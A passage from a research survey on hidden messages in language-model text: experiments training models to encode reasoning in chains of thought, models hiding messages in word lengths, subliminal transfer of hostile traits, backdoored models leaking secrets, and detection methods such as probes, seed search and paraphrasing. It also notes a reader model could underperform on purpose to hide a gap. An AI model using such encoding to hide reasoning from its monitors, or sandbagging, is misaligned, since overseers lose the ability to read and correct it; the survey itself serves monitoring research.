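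Eight frontier models first tried this with only instructions and a few examples. Several could accurately hide numbers they were given without arousing suspicion. When they also had to work out the numbers, they got the first few right but did no better than guessing on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few silently and then wrote them down in disguise, which would be hiding a message rather than reasoning in hidden text. In the shell game, no model got more answers right with hidden notes than with no notes.

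Next they trained Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. The hidden problem had five steps, and each value was either 0 or 1. The model learned the open code almost immediately and learned to hide given values in about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training on encoded reasoning, it had stalled at 69% accuracy on the values. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would score 70% on average.

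The last method, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model finished examples to imitate, so it doesn't have to discover the technique for itself. All six models learned the open code within 200 training steps. The other two tasks took much longer, as measured by the number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy:

| Model | Running total: hiding given numbers | Running total: encoded reasoning | Shell game: hiding given numbers | Shell game: encoded reasoning |
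|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not in 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not in 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not in 21,000 | 1,900 | not in 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not in 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Models needed between 2.4 and 20 times as much training to learn encoded reasoning as to learn to hide given numbers, and in five of the eleven cases they did not learn it. Two of those five cases are only weak evidence that the model couldn't learn it, because the researchers stopped training Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game, after twice the steps that hiding had taken, and several of the successful runs needed more than that.

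The exception was a packing puzzle, in which the model tries many ways to fill a bag with a weight limit and then reports the most valuable one. It can try the packings in any order, so its choices can encode hidden values without making the answer worse. GPT-5.5 did this with only instructions and examples. It hid all 24 steps of a calculation correctly and got the final result right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without notes. Guessing would give 50%. The other eight models in this test failed.

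Qwen3.6-35B also learned the packing version in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger Qwen model learned it even when the researchers rewarded only the correct final result. Its instructions included the encoding method, and the model adopted it because it helped.

To test whether the successful models used their hidden notes, Schulz and colleagues changed one value partway through. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, and others lost track altogether. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence that the models were reading the notes.

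Baherwani and colleagues used a different kind of training to try to get Qwen3-235B to prepare its answer to one question inside its written reasoning about another. The model never did this, because it kept learning easier ways to earn the reward, such as padding the text.

Schulz and colleagues see their results as reassuring for people who monitor chains of thought, and for most text they are. The models had explicit instructions or training, simple problems and plenty of feedback, and a model that developed encoded reasoning by accident would have none of these. But an AI agent's ordinary work is full of choices that hardly matter, such as variable names, and those are more like the packing puzzle than an essay. Only the more capable models succeeded on the puzzle, while the researchers used the strongest training methods on small and medium-sized models.

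Neither study included Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, any later Claude model, or anything from OpenAI after GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 was tested only on the packing puzzle. According to the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its thinking and at completing secret side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 can do encoded reasoning, but it suggests that one obstacle, models' limited control over their chain of thought, is shrinking.

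### Can a model read its own hidden messages better than others can?

If a model hid something in its text, perhaps only another copy of the same model could read it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hide private messages in answers to ordinary requests. Their instructions said how to convert the message, for example into binary digits, but not always how to represent the result in the text. In 28% of Gemini's texts, the researchers could recover the message from word lengths or first letters, although nobody had told it to use them. The figure was 1% for Claude and 0.3% for GPT.

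All three models then tried to read the same 158 texts, which hid messages in their word lengths. Gemini had written 153 of the texts and GPT the other five. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one.

A follow-up test suggests that this apparent private language is a method that can be explained to other models. On 72 of Gemini's texts, which used several kinds of pattern, Claude recovered five messages without help and 57 once the researchers explained how to extract them. GPT improved from 16 to 30. Gemini's code had no key in Kerckhoffs's sense, so its secrecy depended on others not knowing the method.

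The experiment also can't show whether Gemini is good at reading its own messages in particular or hidden messages in general. A fair comparison would need many such texts from each model, but Claude and GPT produced very few.

Some of Gemini's success may be guesswork too. When the researchers edited texts so that the hidden message changed by one letter, Gemini still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was evidently reading the text, but it probably corrected odd spellings in the hidden message.

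In principle, a model's weights could serve as a key. If two copies of a model reliably made the same unusual choice and every other model chose differently, that choice could be used to decode a message. But the company that made the model could run another copy and ask it to read the text, and so could anyone else if the weights were public. The code would therefore hide the message only from people who can't run the model.

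### Subliminal learning

Data from a model can also influence related models without containing anything that people can recognize. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described this effect, and a fuller account appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but had no instructions about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

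Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become hostile and deceptive after training on insecure code. Researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate for comparison models. For a student trained on the teacher's written reasoning about school mathematics, about 8% of answers were harmful or hostile, against less than 1% for comparison models, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no visible sign of the trait.

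The effect depends on whether the models share a starting point. Numbers from one model generally had no effect on a student that started from a different model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because they began training with the same weights.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's training shifts them by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's outputs then change by JΔ, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student learns to copy those outputs by minimizing the squared error, its first small step goes in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own shift, take the product of the two:

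Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but it also covers only a small step, so it doesn't predict how strongly a student will come to prefer owls.

Later studies differ on how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The GPT results can't easily settle the question because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times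 as strong in Gemma, a Google model, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends on accidental details of the weights rather than on what the numbers mean.

The transfer isn't very precise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often picks up a related trait alongside or instead of the teacher's. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested seven traits over repeated rounds of training and found that they usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

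Subliminal learning is a poor example of a secret message because no reader decodes the data. The trait appears only after training changes the student's weights. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model showed no increased preference for owls, even though that same model had written the numbers. A developer could use such training to pass a trait from one model to another without being able to find the trait in the data, much as a student model can inherit traces of a watermark without having its key.

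### Reasoning that only the company can read

Companies already openly use one kind of hidden reasoning in commercial products. When a developer's program uses one of OpenAI's reasoning models, the response can include a "reasoning item". According to the specification quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, this item contains a summary and, on request, the reasoning itself in encrypted form. OpenAI's reference page for its Ruby library describes the same encrypted field.

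The developer's program stores the encrypted block, which the developer can't read, and sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. This is useful when OpenAI isn't storing the conversation. In another forum thread, *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, a developer advises others to send back what they received, though they can also leave it out.

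Anthropic's risk report likewise says that Claude's users see automatic summaries of its reasoning. Users can follow the main steps from a summary, but they can't check it against the original reasoning.

Encrypted reasoning fits "only its creators can decode" better than anything a model has done by itself, but it isn't steganography, and the customer can see roughly how long the reasoning is. The model didn't choose to hide the reasoning, which may be in plain English inside the company.

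If a model hid a second meaning in the wording of its chain of thought, customers and independent researchers who saw only a summary could not find it, because the summary uses different words.

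## Can an outsider find hidden content without the key?

An outsider can sometimes find hidden content without the key if the hiding method has a weakness. When texts with hidden messages have exactly the same probabilities as ordinary texts, no test on the text alone can detect the messages. Outsiders therefore look for distorted word frequencies, reused or short keys, traces inside the model, or signs that a text helps one reader more than another.

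### What no test can do

A test for hidden messages flags some texts and clears the rest. Let P(x) again be the probability that the AI writes text x when it isn't hiding a message, and Q(x) the probability when it is. The false positive rate is the sum of P(x) over the flagged texts, and the detection rate is the sum of Q(x) over the same texts. If P and Q are identical, the two rates are equal. A test that catches 80% of hidden messages will also flag 80% of innocent texts, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

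If P and Q are close but not identical, the divergence D from Cachin's definition sets a limit. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ √(D × ln 2 / 2)

For a text with a divergence of 0.01 bits, a test with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 7% of hidden messages. The divergences of independent texts add up, so a warden who reads many texts has a much better chance of detecting hidden messages. For a hundred such texts, the total divergence is 1 bit and the limit rises to about 60%.

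### Comparing a text with clean text

Hidden content is easiest to find when it uses characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. Some marking methods insert invisible Unicode characters between the visible ones. In tests for *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could always tell the marked text from the original, but no model could extract the hidden content. The paper concludes that such marks are still usable, but anyone who notices the invisible characters can delete them.

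To detect a message hidden in the choice of words, an outsider needs to know how often each word would normally appear. Someone with a copy of the model and the prompt can calculate this probability, p, for each token. They can then compare the text's average surprise, log₂(1/p) per token, with the model's entropy. The two should be about equal in text the model wrote normally. If a careless sender lets hidden bits choose between "Caesar" and its unlikely alternative, the surprise at those points averages 2.2 bits instead of the normal 0.29, so a handful of them would be enough to reveal the hidden message's presence.

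Human writing has no such exact reference, so a warden who expected Reddit posts would have no clear reason to flag Norelli and Bronstein's cover texts.

Anwar and colleagues argue that finding a reference for a chain of thought is circular, because an investigator collecting clean examples of a model's reasoning would already have to know which examples were clean. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so one model's reasoning is a poor reference for another's. Researchers often instead ask a second model whether the text looks suspicious, but that leaves cases like o3's odd wording unresolved.

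A similar problem arises when someone may have tampered with a model. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) consider an organization that gives confidential material to a model without knowing that an attacker has trained it to leak secrets through the wording of its answers. Comparing the model with the original will show a difference, but this doesn't prove tampering, because even harmless further training changes a model's word probabilities.

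Large leaks should be easier to notice than Westphal and colleagues suggest. They argue that even a large leak can stay within the normal range, and give an example in which each token conveys ten hidden bits at a divergence of only 0.038 bits. But the example assumes that the token needed to encode the hidden bits is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%. With ten bits per token, the needed token would usually be much less likely. If its probability were one in 10,000, the same formula would give a divergence of about 1.9 bits per token. Small leaks may well be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary training.

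### Questioning a model thousands of times

An outsider who can question a chatbot can test whether it has a watermark, because companies reuse their keys. Under any one key, even a distortion-free watermark always favours the same words after a given window of tokens.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues based a test for red-green watermarks on this in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). They ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits, and collect 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten verbs and nine digits. In a watermarked model, the repeated digit fills the window, so it determines which fruits the key makes more likely, whatever the verb. The test looks for digits that shift the choice in the same direction after most of the verbs. To estimate how often chance would produce a pattern this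 consistent, they shuffle the 90 results 10,000 times and count how many shuffled versions score as high as the real one. The test cost less than $3 at late-2024 prices.

Two cheaper tests look for other kinds of watermark. Some watermarks take their random numbers from a fixed list and start each answer at a random place in it. If the list has n starting places, a prompt can have at most n different answers, and the expected number of different answers in N attempts is

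n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴺ)

An unmarked model that continues "This is the story of" for 50 tokens should give 1,000 different answers in 1,000 attempts. A marked model that picks at random from 256 starting places, each of which always leads to the same answer, should give only about 251.

The other test is for watermarks that keep a list of windows already used. The tester repeatedly asks the model to choose between two fruits while the window is on the list, which reveals the unmarked probabilities. The tester then repeats the questions after the company's software has cleared the list. If the proportion of answers naming each fruit changes, the model is probably marked.

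On seven open models, the tests found the right kind of watermark in almost every setting and rarely raised a false alarm. The red-green test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma-7B, a Google model that the researchers had watermarked themselves. It found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but none of these models' makers had said they were watermarked.

A test for SynthID-Text needs a run of digits exactly as long as the window. In a longer run the same window appears twice, and the software doesn't add the watermark after a window it has already used, so the mark is missing where the tester looks for it. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev also tested the Gemini 1.5 API in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (2024) and found no reliable evidence of a watermark. At the time, Google marked only text from Gemini's app and website, which weren't suitable for thousands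 of similar prompts. By the end of 2024, the tests had succeeded only on watermarks that the testers had installed.

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general test. The model is asked to write a meaningless string such as "abcd" before it names a country with a large population. If changing the string shifts the answers to two similar questions in the same way, a key is probably responsible. On four of the open models tested, the similarity score for these shifts was at most 0.05 without a watermark, between 0.33 and 0.53 with a basic red-green watermark, and between 0.75 and 0.91 with Aaronson's rule. The high scores for Aaronson's rule make sense because its key completely determines each word.

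None of these tests should work on Christ and colleagues' undetectable watermark, which almost never uses the same random numbers twice. A successful test shows that a model has a watermark, but it doesn't let the outsider check whether a particular essay came from that model.

### An audit of Claude

Once Anthropic announced its watermark, outsiders had a commercial model they knew was marked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried the red-green test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten set-ups in September 2026 and did not detect the watermark in any of them.

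One possible reason is that the software counts windows in the prompt as already used. The tester's prompt spells out the run of digits that the model copies, so the software wouldn't mark the word that the test measures. When Desyatirikov added this feature to SynthID-Text on a small open model, the test went from clearly detecting the watermark to not detecting it at all, although the watermark was still active elsewhere in the text. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether Claude's software works this way.

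Attempts to avoid the problem led to false alarms. One version of the prompt used wording such as "twelve copies of digit 3" so that the run itself didn't appear in the prompt. But naming a digit affected the choice of fruit even in an unmarked open model. Another version compared two lines of the same answer. It gave a positive result for Fable but also for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic then listed as unmarked.

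The final version used forty-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. The prompt showed each number with spaces between the digits, and the model had to write it without them, so the unbroken run of digits it wrote wasn't in the prompt. Fable's preference among four fruits varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The preferences of two Claude models without a listed watermark varied by 7 and 12 points.

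This result is inconclusive under a rule Desyatirikov set in advance, because Fable's refusals were uneven. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some last digits about twice as often as others, which could create a pattern by itself. In a later check, an unmarked open model, Qwen3-8B, varied by 59 points in the same test.

By 8 November, Anthropic had listed the two comparison models as marked too, which happened to make a better experiment possible. When Desyatirikov tested them again, one now showed a shift as large as Fable's, with the same pattern across the digits and no refusals. Adding a watermark shouldn't alter a model's natural habits, so they can't easily explain the change, but a key shared with Fable could. This is the best evidence so far that an outsider can detect Claude's watermark. However, the test depended on having results from before the change, and the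 ten earlier failures show that a negative result is poor evidence that a model is unmarked.

### Trying every seed

Some popular programs for running language models generate random numbers from a seed of only 32 bits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider can try all of them in about 12 seconds and identify the one that produced a text.

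They concentrated on llama.cpp, a common program for running open models. For each token, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes the token whose stretch of the line, as in range coding, contains that number. Someone with the same model can reconstruct the stretch from lᵢ to hᵢ for every token in the finished text. For each possible seed s, they then calculate the numbers uᵢ(s) that it would have produced and count the hits:

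H(s) = the number of positions i where lᵢ ≤ uᵢ(s) < hᵢ

If the outsider has the exact prompt, the true seed matches every token, while a wrong seed matches only by chance. If each token were a choice between two equally likely options, a given wrong seed would match the first n tokens with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. After 32 tokens, about one wrong seed would still match. After 50, the probability that any would is about one in 260,000. Real text often leaves less choice per token, so the search needs more tokens. With the prompt and 300 tokens, accuracy reached 100% for some models and kinds of text, and the search took about 35 seconds on one graphics card.

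An outsider who doesn't have the prompt can substitute a neutral one. The stretches are then slightly wrong, so even the true seed sometimes misses, but it still gets far more hits than any other seed. This version was almost always right with 600 to 800 tokens. It works only under certain sampling settings, and both versions require the unedited text and the model that generated it.

Mächtle and colleagues say the seed can hide a 32-bit message. Every text that this software samples has a seed, whether or not anyone chose it, and an encrypted message would look like any other random seed. The search can therefore recover the message without showing that it is one. It does show that a particular model and program probably produced the text.

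A long key makes this method impractical. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a 128-bit key has 96 more bits than a 32-bit seed. At 12 seconds for every 2³² keys, a billion machines would need about 30 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

### Looking inside the model

If a model encodes its reasoning, the original meaning may still be present in its internal calculations. Fang and Marks (2025) tried to read it there in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The model still gave its final answers in English.

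The researchers then used the logit lens. A language model's last step turns the numbers in its final layer into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, which shows the word the model would favour if it stopped there. One test question asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. While the model spelled out a word in cipher, the logit lens often showed the English word, most clearly at layer 58.

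Fang and Marks collected these words, dropped the repeats, and had a small model turn the rest into readable paragraphs, all without using the cipher. A larger model compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning and rated the best versions fairly close, especially when the researchers kept only words with high logit-lens scores.

This was a favourable case for the outsider. The model had learned the cipher from translations of English reasoning, so it may have kept working in English and enciphered each word only at the end. Fang and Marks warn that a code that developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely. ROT-13 also looks like gibberish, so the experiment tested whether an outsider could read a code but not whether they would notice a disguised one.

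Westphal and colleagues looked inside models for signs of tampering. Their altered models took a four-letter secret from the prompt, encoded it as 32 bits, and hid the bits in the wording of the answer. The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts with different secrets, then trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict the secret or its hidden bits from the model's internal numbers. Because the secret is in the prompt, a probe can also succeed on an unaltered model. The evidence of tampering is that the probe predicts more accurately on the suspect model than on the original.

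Probes on the final layer predicted the hidden bits with 95–100% accuracy on most of the altered models, compared with about 60% on the originals. To train these probes, the investigator must know how the attacker turned secrets into bits. Other probes were trained to recover the secret directly, without that knowledge. They also did better on the altered models, but by a smaller margin.

In a control experiment, Westphal and colleagues made the secret impossible to decode from the text. The direct probes still found a difference in six of eight cases, and the bit probes in three. Both times the direct probes failed, the model was a version of Ministral-8B in which training had changed all the weights. The investigator also needs the original model for comparison and some idea of what kind of secret to look for. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may learn to train models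 in ways that these probes miss.

Neither technique is suited to finding content that a company hides at the sampling step, because the key affects the model's internal numbers only through the words it has already written.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues express their comparison of two readers as a formula. If U is a reader's best average score on some task, the information that the reader can use from the text is

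I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

The steganographic gap is then

Δ = I(reader who knows the code) − I(reader who doesn't)

Suppose both readers answer 40% of the questions correctly without the text. With the text, the reader who knows the code gets 90% and the other gets 50%. Their gains are 50 and 10 points, a gap of 40 points. Dividing 40 by 50, the gain of the reader who knows the code, gives a normalised gap of 0.8. A value of 1 means that only the reader who knows the code benefits, and 0 means that both benefit equally.

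The steganographic gap can reveal hidden messages that no statistical test can find. Pinsker's inequality limits what anyone can infer from a text's probabilities, but the gap doesn't depend on them. Even a perfectly hidden message helps whoever can decode it, and an investigator can observe that help in the reader's decisions without needing clean text for comparison. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, while a long message that doesn't affect the task produces none.

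Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created. In the simplest experiment, they applied ROT-13 to a growing share of the words in a chain of thought before showing it to the second reader. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

In another experiment, they trained a model to keep track of coin flips in code, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The gap was 0.92 when the second reader had learned no code, 0.29 when it had learned only "Sun" and "Moon", and about zero when it was a copy of the first. Giving the second reader more time to think also narrowed the gap in these tests, because it worked out the code words more often.

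The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. ROT-13 leaves numerals unchanged, so a partly enciphered solution to a mathematics problem was almost as useful to the second reader as to the first, and the gap was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to say whether the same text mentioned being in a test. An investigator who chose only the mathematics task would have missed the hidden comments.

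The measure deliberately leaves out bias that any capable reader can pick up, because such bias isn't a secret code. In an experiment with loan applications, a model learned to summarize English applicants' forms in a negative tone and Welsh applicants' in a positive one, and then to base its decisions on the summaries. An untrained model could use the tone just as well, and both predicted the decisions with 88% accuracy. There was therefore no positive gap, even though the summaries were biased.

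All these experiments used ciphers, code words or tone, so the claim that the measure can detect perfectly hidden messages rests on the definition, and nobody has yet shown it in a test. The investigator also needs a reader who can decode the text. A suspected model can be that reader, but when two people share a key, one of them must cooperate.

A model acting as the intended reader may also hide the gap by performing badly on purpose or by saving the information until after the test. A gap can also appear simply because the second reader is less capable, so Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with several readers.

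### Rewording the reasoning

If a model's reasoning depended on a code in its exact wording, paraphrasing the reasoning should make the model's answers worse. In Anthropic's mathematics test of Claude Mythos Preview, paraphrasing did not do so.

Anthropic has also used a more elaborate version to look for codes that a model learns during reinforcement learning. Researchers collect the trained model's reasoning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy does better, the original reasoning may have contained a code.

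Anwar and colleagues point out that either result can mislead. The scores can be equal even when the text contains a code, because some codes survive paraphrasing and the copies may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples. The scores can also differ when there is no code, because the paraphrase may have left out a genuine step of the reasoning.

Paraphrasing can also expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning so that the steganographic gap shrank but the reader who knew the code still gave the same answers. The rewording nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the reader who didn't know the code.

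### Which methods are open to whom

Customers of a closed chatbot can examine its text and ask it questions, but they can't inspect its internals or run a seed search, and they may see only a summary of its reasoning. Only the company and people it gives access to can use most of the methods below on a closed model. Anyone with enough computing power can use them on an open model.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can miss |
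|---|---|---|
| Comparison with clean text | The text and a reliable reference, ideally the same model and prompt | Hiding that preserves the model's probabilities |
| Repeated questioning | Thousands of answers from the model, ideally also from an unmarked version | Watermarks that don't reuse random numbers or that the test's prompts happen to turn off |
| Seed search | The unedited text, the same model and its sampling settings | Messages under a long key |
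| Logit lens | The model's internals | Codes that don't correspond to ordinary words inside the model |
| Linear probes | The internals of the model and of the original version, with examples of known secrets | Unexpected kinds of secret, and models trained to avoid the probes |
| Comparing two readers | The text, a reader who can decode it and a similar one who can't | Information that doesn't affect the chosen task, or that the first reader saves for later |
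| Rewording | The full chain of thought and a way to run or retrain the model on a paraphrase | Codes that survive the paraphrase |

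## How is a real hidden message told apart from a coincidence?

A claim to have found a hidden message is convincing if a rule fixed in advance turns the text into something meaningful, and if chance would rarely produce such a result across everyone's attempts. Enthusiasts often overlook the number of attempts. A long text contains so many patterns that someone free to choose among them can find almost any message.

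### The Shakespeare ciphers

For about a century from 1850, many readers searched Shakespeare's plays for a coded confession that Francis Bacon had written them. Bacon had invented a cipher that could hide such a message. As Sherman explains in *How to Make Anything Signify Anything* (2010), the cipher turns each letter of the secret into a group of five a's and b's, and the printer then sets each letter of an ordinary text in one typeface to represent an a or another to represent a b. Elizabeth Wells Gallup, a schoolteacher from Michigan, believed she could read such messages in the early editions. But the printing was haphazard, so she had to judge which typeface each letter belonged to, and her expectations could influence each decision.

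Two of her younger colleagues, William and Elizebeth Friedman, lost faith in the project and became leading American codebreakers. In *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957), they reviewed the supposed proofs and set two conditions for any solution. The decoded text must be grammatical and meaningful, though it needn't be true. The rule and key must be unambiguous, so that anyone who applies them strictly gets that text and no other.

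The politician Ignatius Donnelly's method failed the second test badly. Donnelly used page numbers, word counts and "root numbers" to extract a statement that "Shak'st spurre" had never written a word of the plays. According to Time's *Scrambled Ciphers & Bacon*, another scholar then used Donnelly's methods to produce "Master Will I Am Shak'st spurre writ the play". The Friedmans applied a different enthusiast's method to a page of *Julius Caesar* and got the result that Theodore Roosevelt was the author.

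Some hidden messages pass both tests. *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* applies the Friedmans' demands to the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book from 1499. The decorated capitals that open its chapters, taken in order, spell a 38-letter Latin sentence about Brother Francesco Colonna's love for Polia. The odds against just the first six letters appearing by chance are about 100 million to one. A fair calculation would also count every other sentence that might have impressed a reader, but with 38 letters and such a simple rule, this correction makes no practical difference.

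### The Bible code

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published what looked like a much more careful claim in the journal *Statistical Science*. They searched the Hebrew text of Genesis for words spelled by evenly spaced letters, the way every third letter of "generalization" spells "Nazi". They looked for the names of famous rabbis who lived long after Genesis was written, along with the dates of their births or deaths, and measured how close each name was to the right date. When they shuffled the dates among the rabbis, hardly any arrangement put the names and dates as close together. They estimated the probability of such a result by chance at 1 in 60,000.

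In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues traced the result to the list of names. A rabbi can have many names, just as John F. Kennedy can be "JFK" or "Jack Kennedy", and the original list included fewer than half of those available. McKay and colleagues dropped 20 names from the list, kept the other 83 and added 29. With the new list, the same test showed nothing unusual in Genesis but gave a result of one in a million in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

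The 1 in 60,000 already included a standard adjustment for multiple attempts, called the Bonferroni correction. The original team had used four measures of closeness, so they multiplied the probability from the best one by four. But this covered only the four measures, and the choice of names offered far more freedom. The result also depended heavily on four of the 32 rabbis. Without them, the probability rose to an unremarkable 1 in 30.

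The *War and Peace* test shows that a favourable list of names could have produced the result, but not that it did. A repeat of the experiment gives better evidence. McKay and colleagues asked a historian who hadn't seen the original list to compile names for the same rabbis. Even on the most favourable measure, about 23% of the shuffled arrangements then did at least as well as the true one. The figure was 40% for a new group of 26 rabbis. Many small decisions by people who hope for a result can add up to a strong bias, even if nobody cheats.

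Robert Kass, who had introduced the 1994 paper in the journal as a "challenging puzzle", accepted the explanation. He compared the problem to a clinical trial without a strict protocol, in which each departure from the plan gives a surprising pattern another chance to appear.

### How long a message must be

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to calculate when a decoded message is too long to be an accident. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, recommends the calculation for judging doubtful claims. It gives a length called the unicity distance:

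U = H(K) / R

H(K) is the entropy of the key, which is 128 bits for a random 128-bit key. R is the redundancy of the language, meaning the capacity each letter loses because English is predictable. A letter chosen at random from the 26 in the alphabet, all equally likely, would convey 4.7 bits. If a letter of English conveys about 1.5 bits, the redundancy is about 3.2 bits per letter, and the unicity distance is 128/3.2, or about 40 letters.

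The formula comes from counting wrong keys. If each wrong key produces random letters, the chance that n letters make sense is about 1 in 2 to the power Rn. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so the expected number of sensible messages that arise by chance is

2^(128 − 3.2n)

With 30 letters, someone who could try every key would expect to find about four billion false messages. The expected number falls to one at 40 letters and to about one in four billion at 50. Shapiro uses a slightly higher redundancy, 3.53 bits per letter, which would reduce the unicity distance to 36 letters, but also suggests requiring perhaps 50% more than the unicity distance to allow for errors in the estimate.

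Nobody can try 2¹²⁸ keys. If the cipher is sound, a claimant can't work backwards from a desired message to a key that produces it, and trying 2⁶⁴ keys would on average turn up only one false message of 20 letters. The 40-letter standard is safer because it also protects against a claimant who has found a shortcut.

A very short message can be convincing if there are few possible keys. In an early copy of Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, someone wrote "YB: YRFGRE" in the margin beside a line that introduces a knight. Shifting each letter 12 places in the 24-letter Elizabethan alphabet gives "LO: LESTER", which probably means Lord Leicester, a favourite of Queen Elizabeth. There are only 24 possible shifts. Shapiro generously allows for 10,000 acceptable eight-letter messages and still finds about one chance in 458,000 that any shift would produce one of them. If the decoder could instead replace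 each letter with any other letter, the key would have about 88 bits of entropy, and eight letters would prove nothing.

Real messages sometimes contain mistakes, which makes them harder to confirm. The Zodiac Killer sent ciphers to Californian newspapers, and one of them, 340 characters long, went unsolved until 2020. Its solution includes spelling errors and poor grammar. A decoder who may correct errors can accept more possible messages, so the message has to be longer to rule out coincidence. Láng, in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, describes an earlier solution that covered only about half of the text and failed to convince experts. The 2020 solution covered the whole text, other people tested the solution and got similar results, and the FBI confirmed it.

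### Counting every attempt

The same reasoning applies to watermarks, where the evidence is a high score instead of a readable sentence. Suppose an investigator tests a text against every possible 32-bit key, with a false positive rate of 1% for each. There are 4.29 billion keys, so about 43 million will match by chance. To keep the chance of even one false match to 1%, the false positive rate for each key must be about one in 430 billion.

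A high score is weaker evidence of a hidden message when many keys have been tried. Under Aaronson's rule, a marked text of 200 even choices scores 300 on average, and only about one unmarked text in three billion scores as high. If the company tests its one key, a score of 300 is enough to conclude that the text is marked, but if someone tries all 4.29 billion keys, one or two wrong ones will probably reach 300 as well.

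A little more text can offset the effect of trying many more keys. With 250 even choices instead of 200, the chance that at least one wrong key would match a typical marked text's score is about 1%. The true seed could therefore stand out clearly from billions of others when Mächtle and colleagues searched every 32-bit seed.

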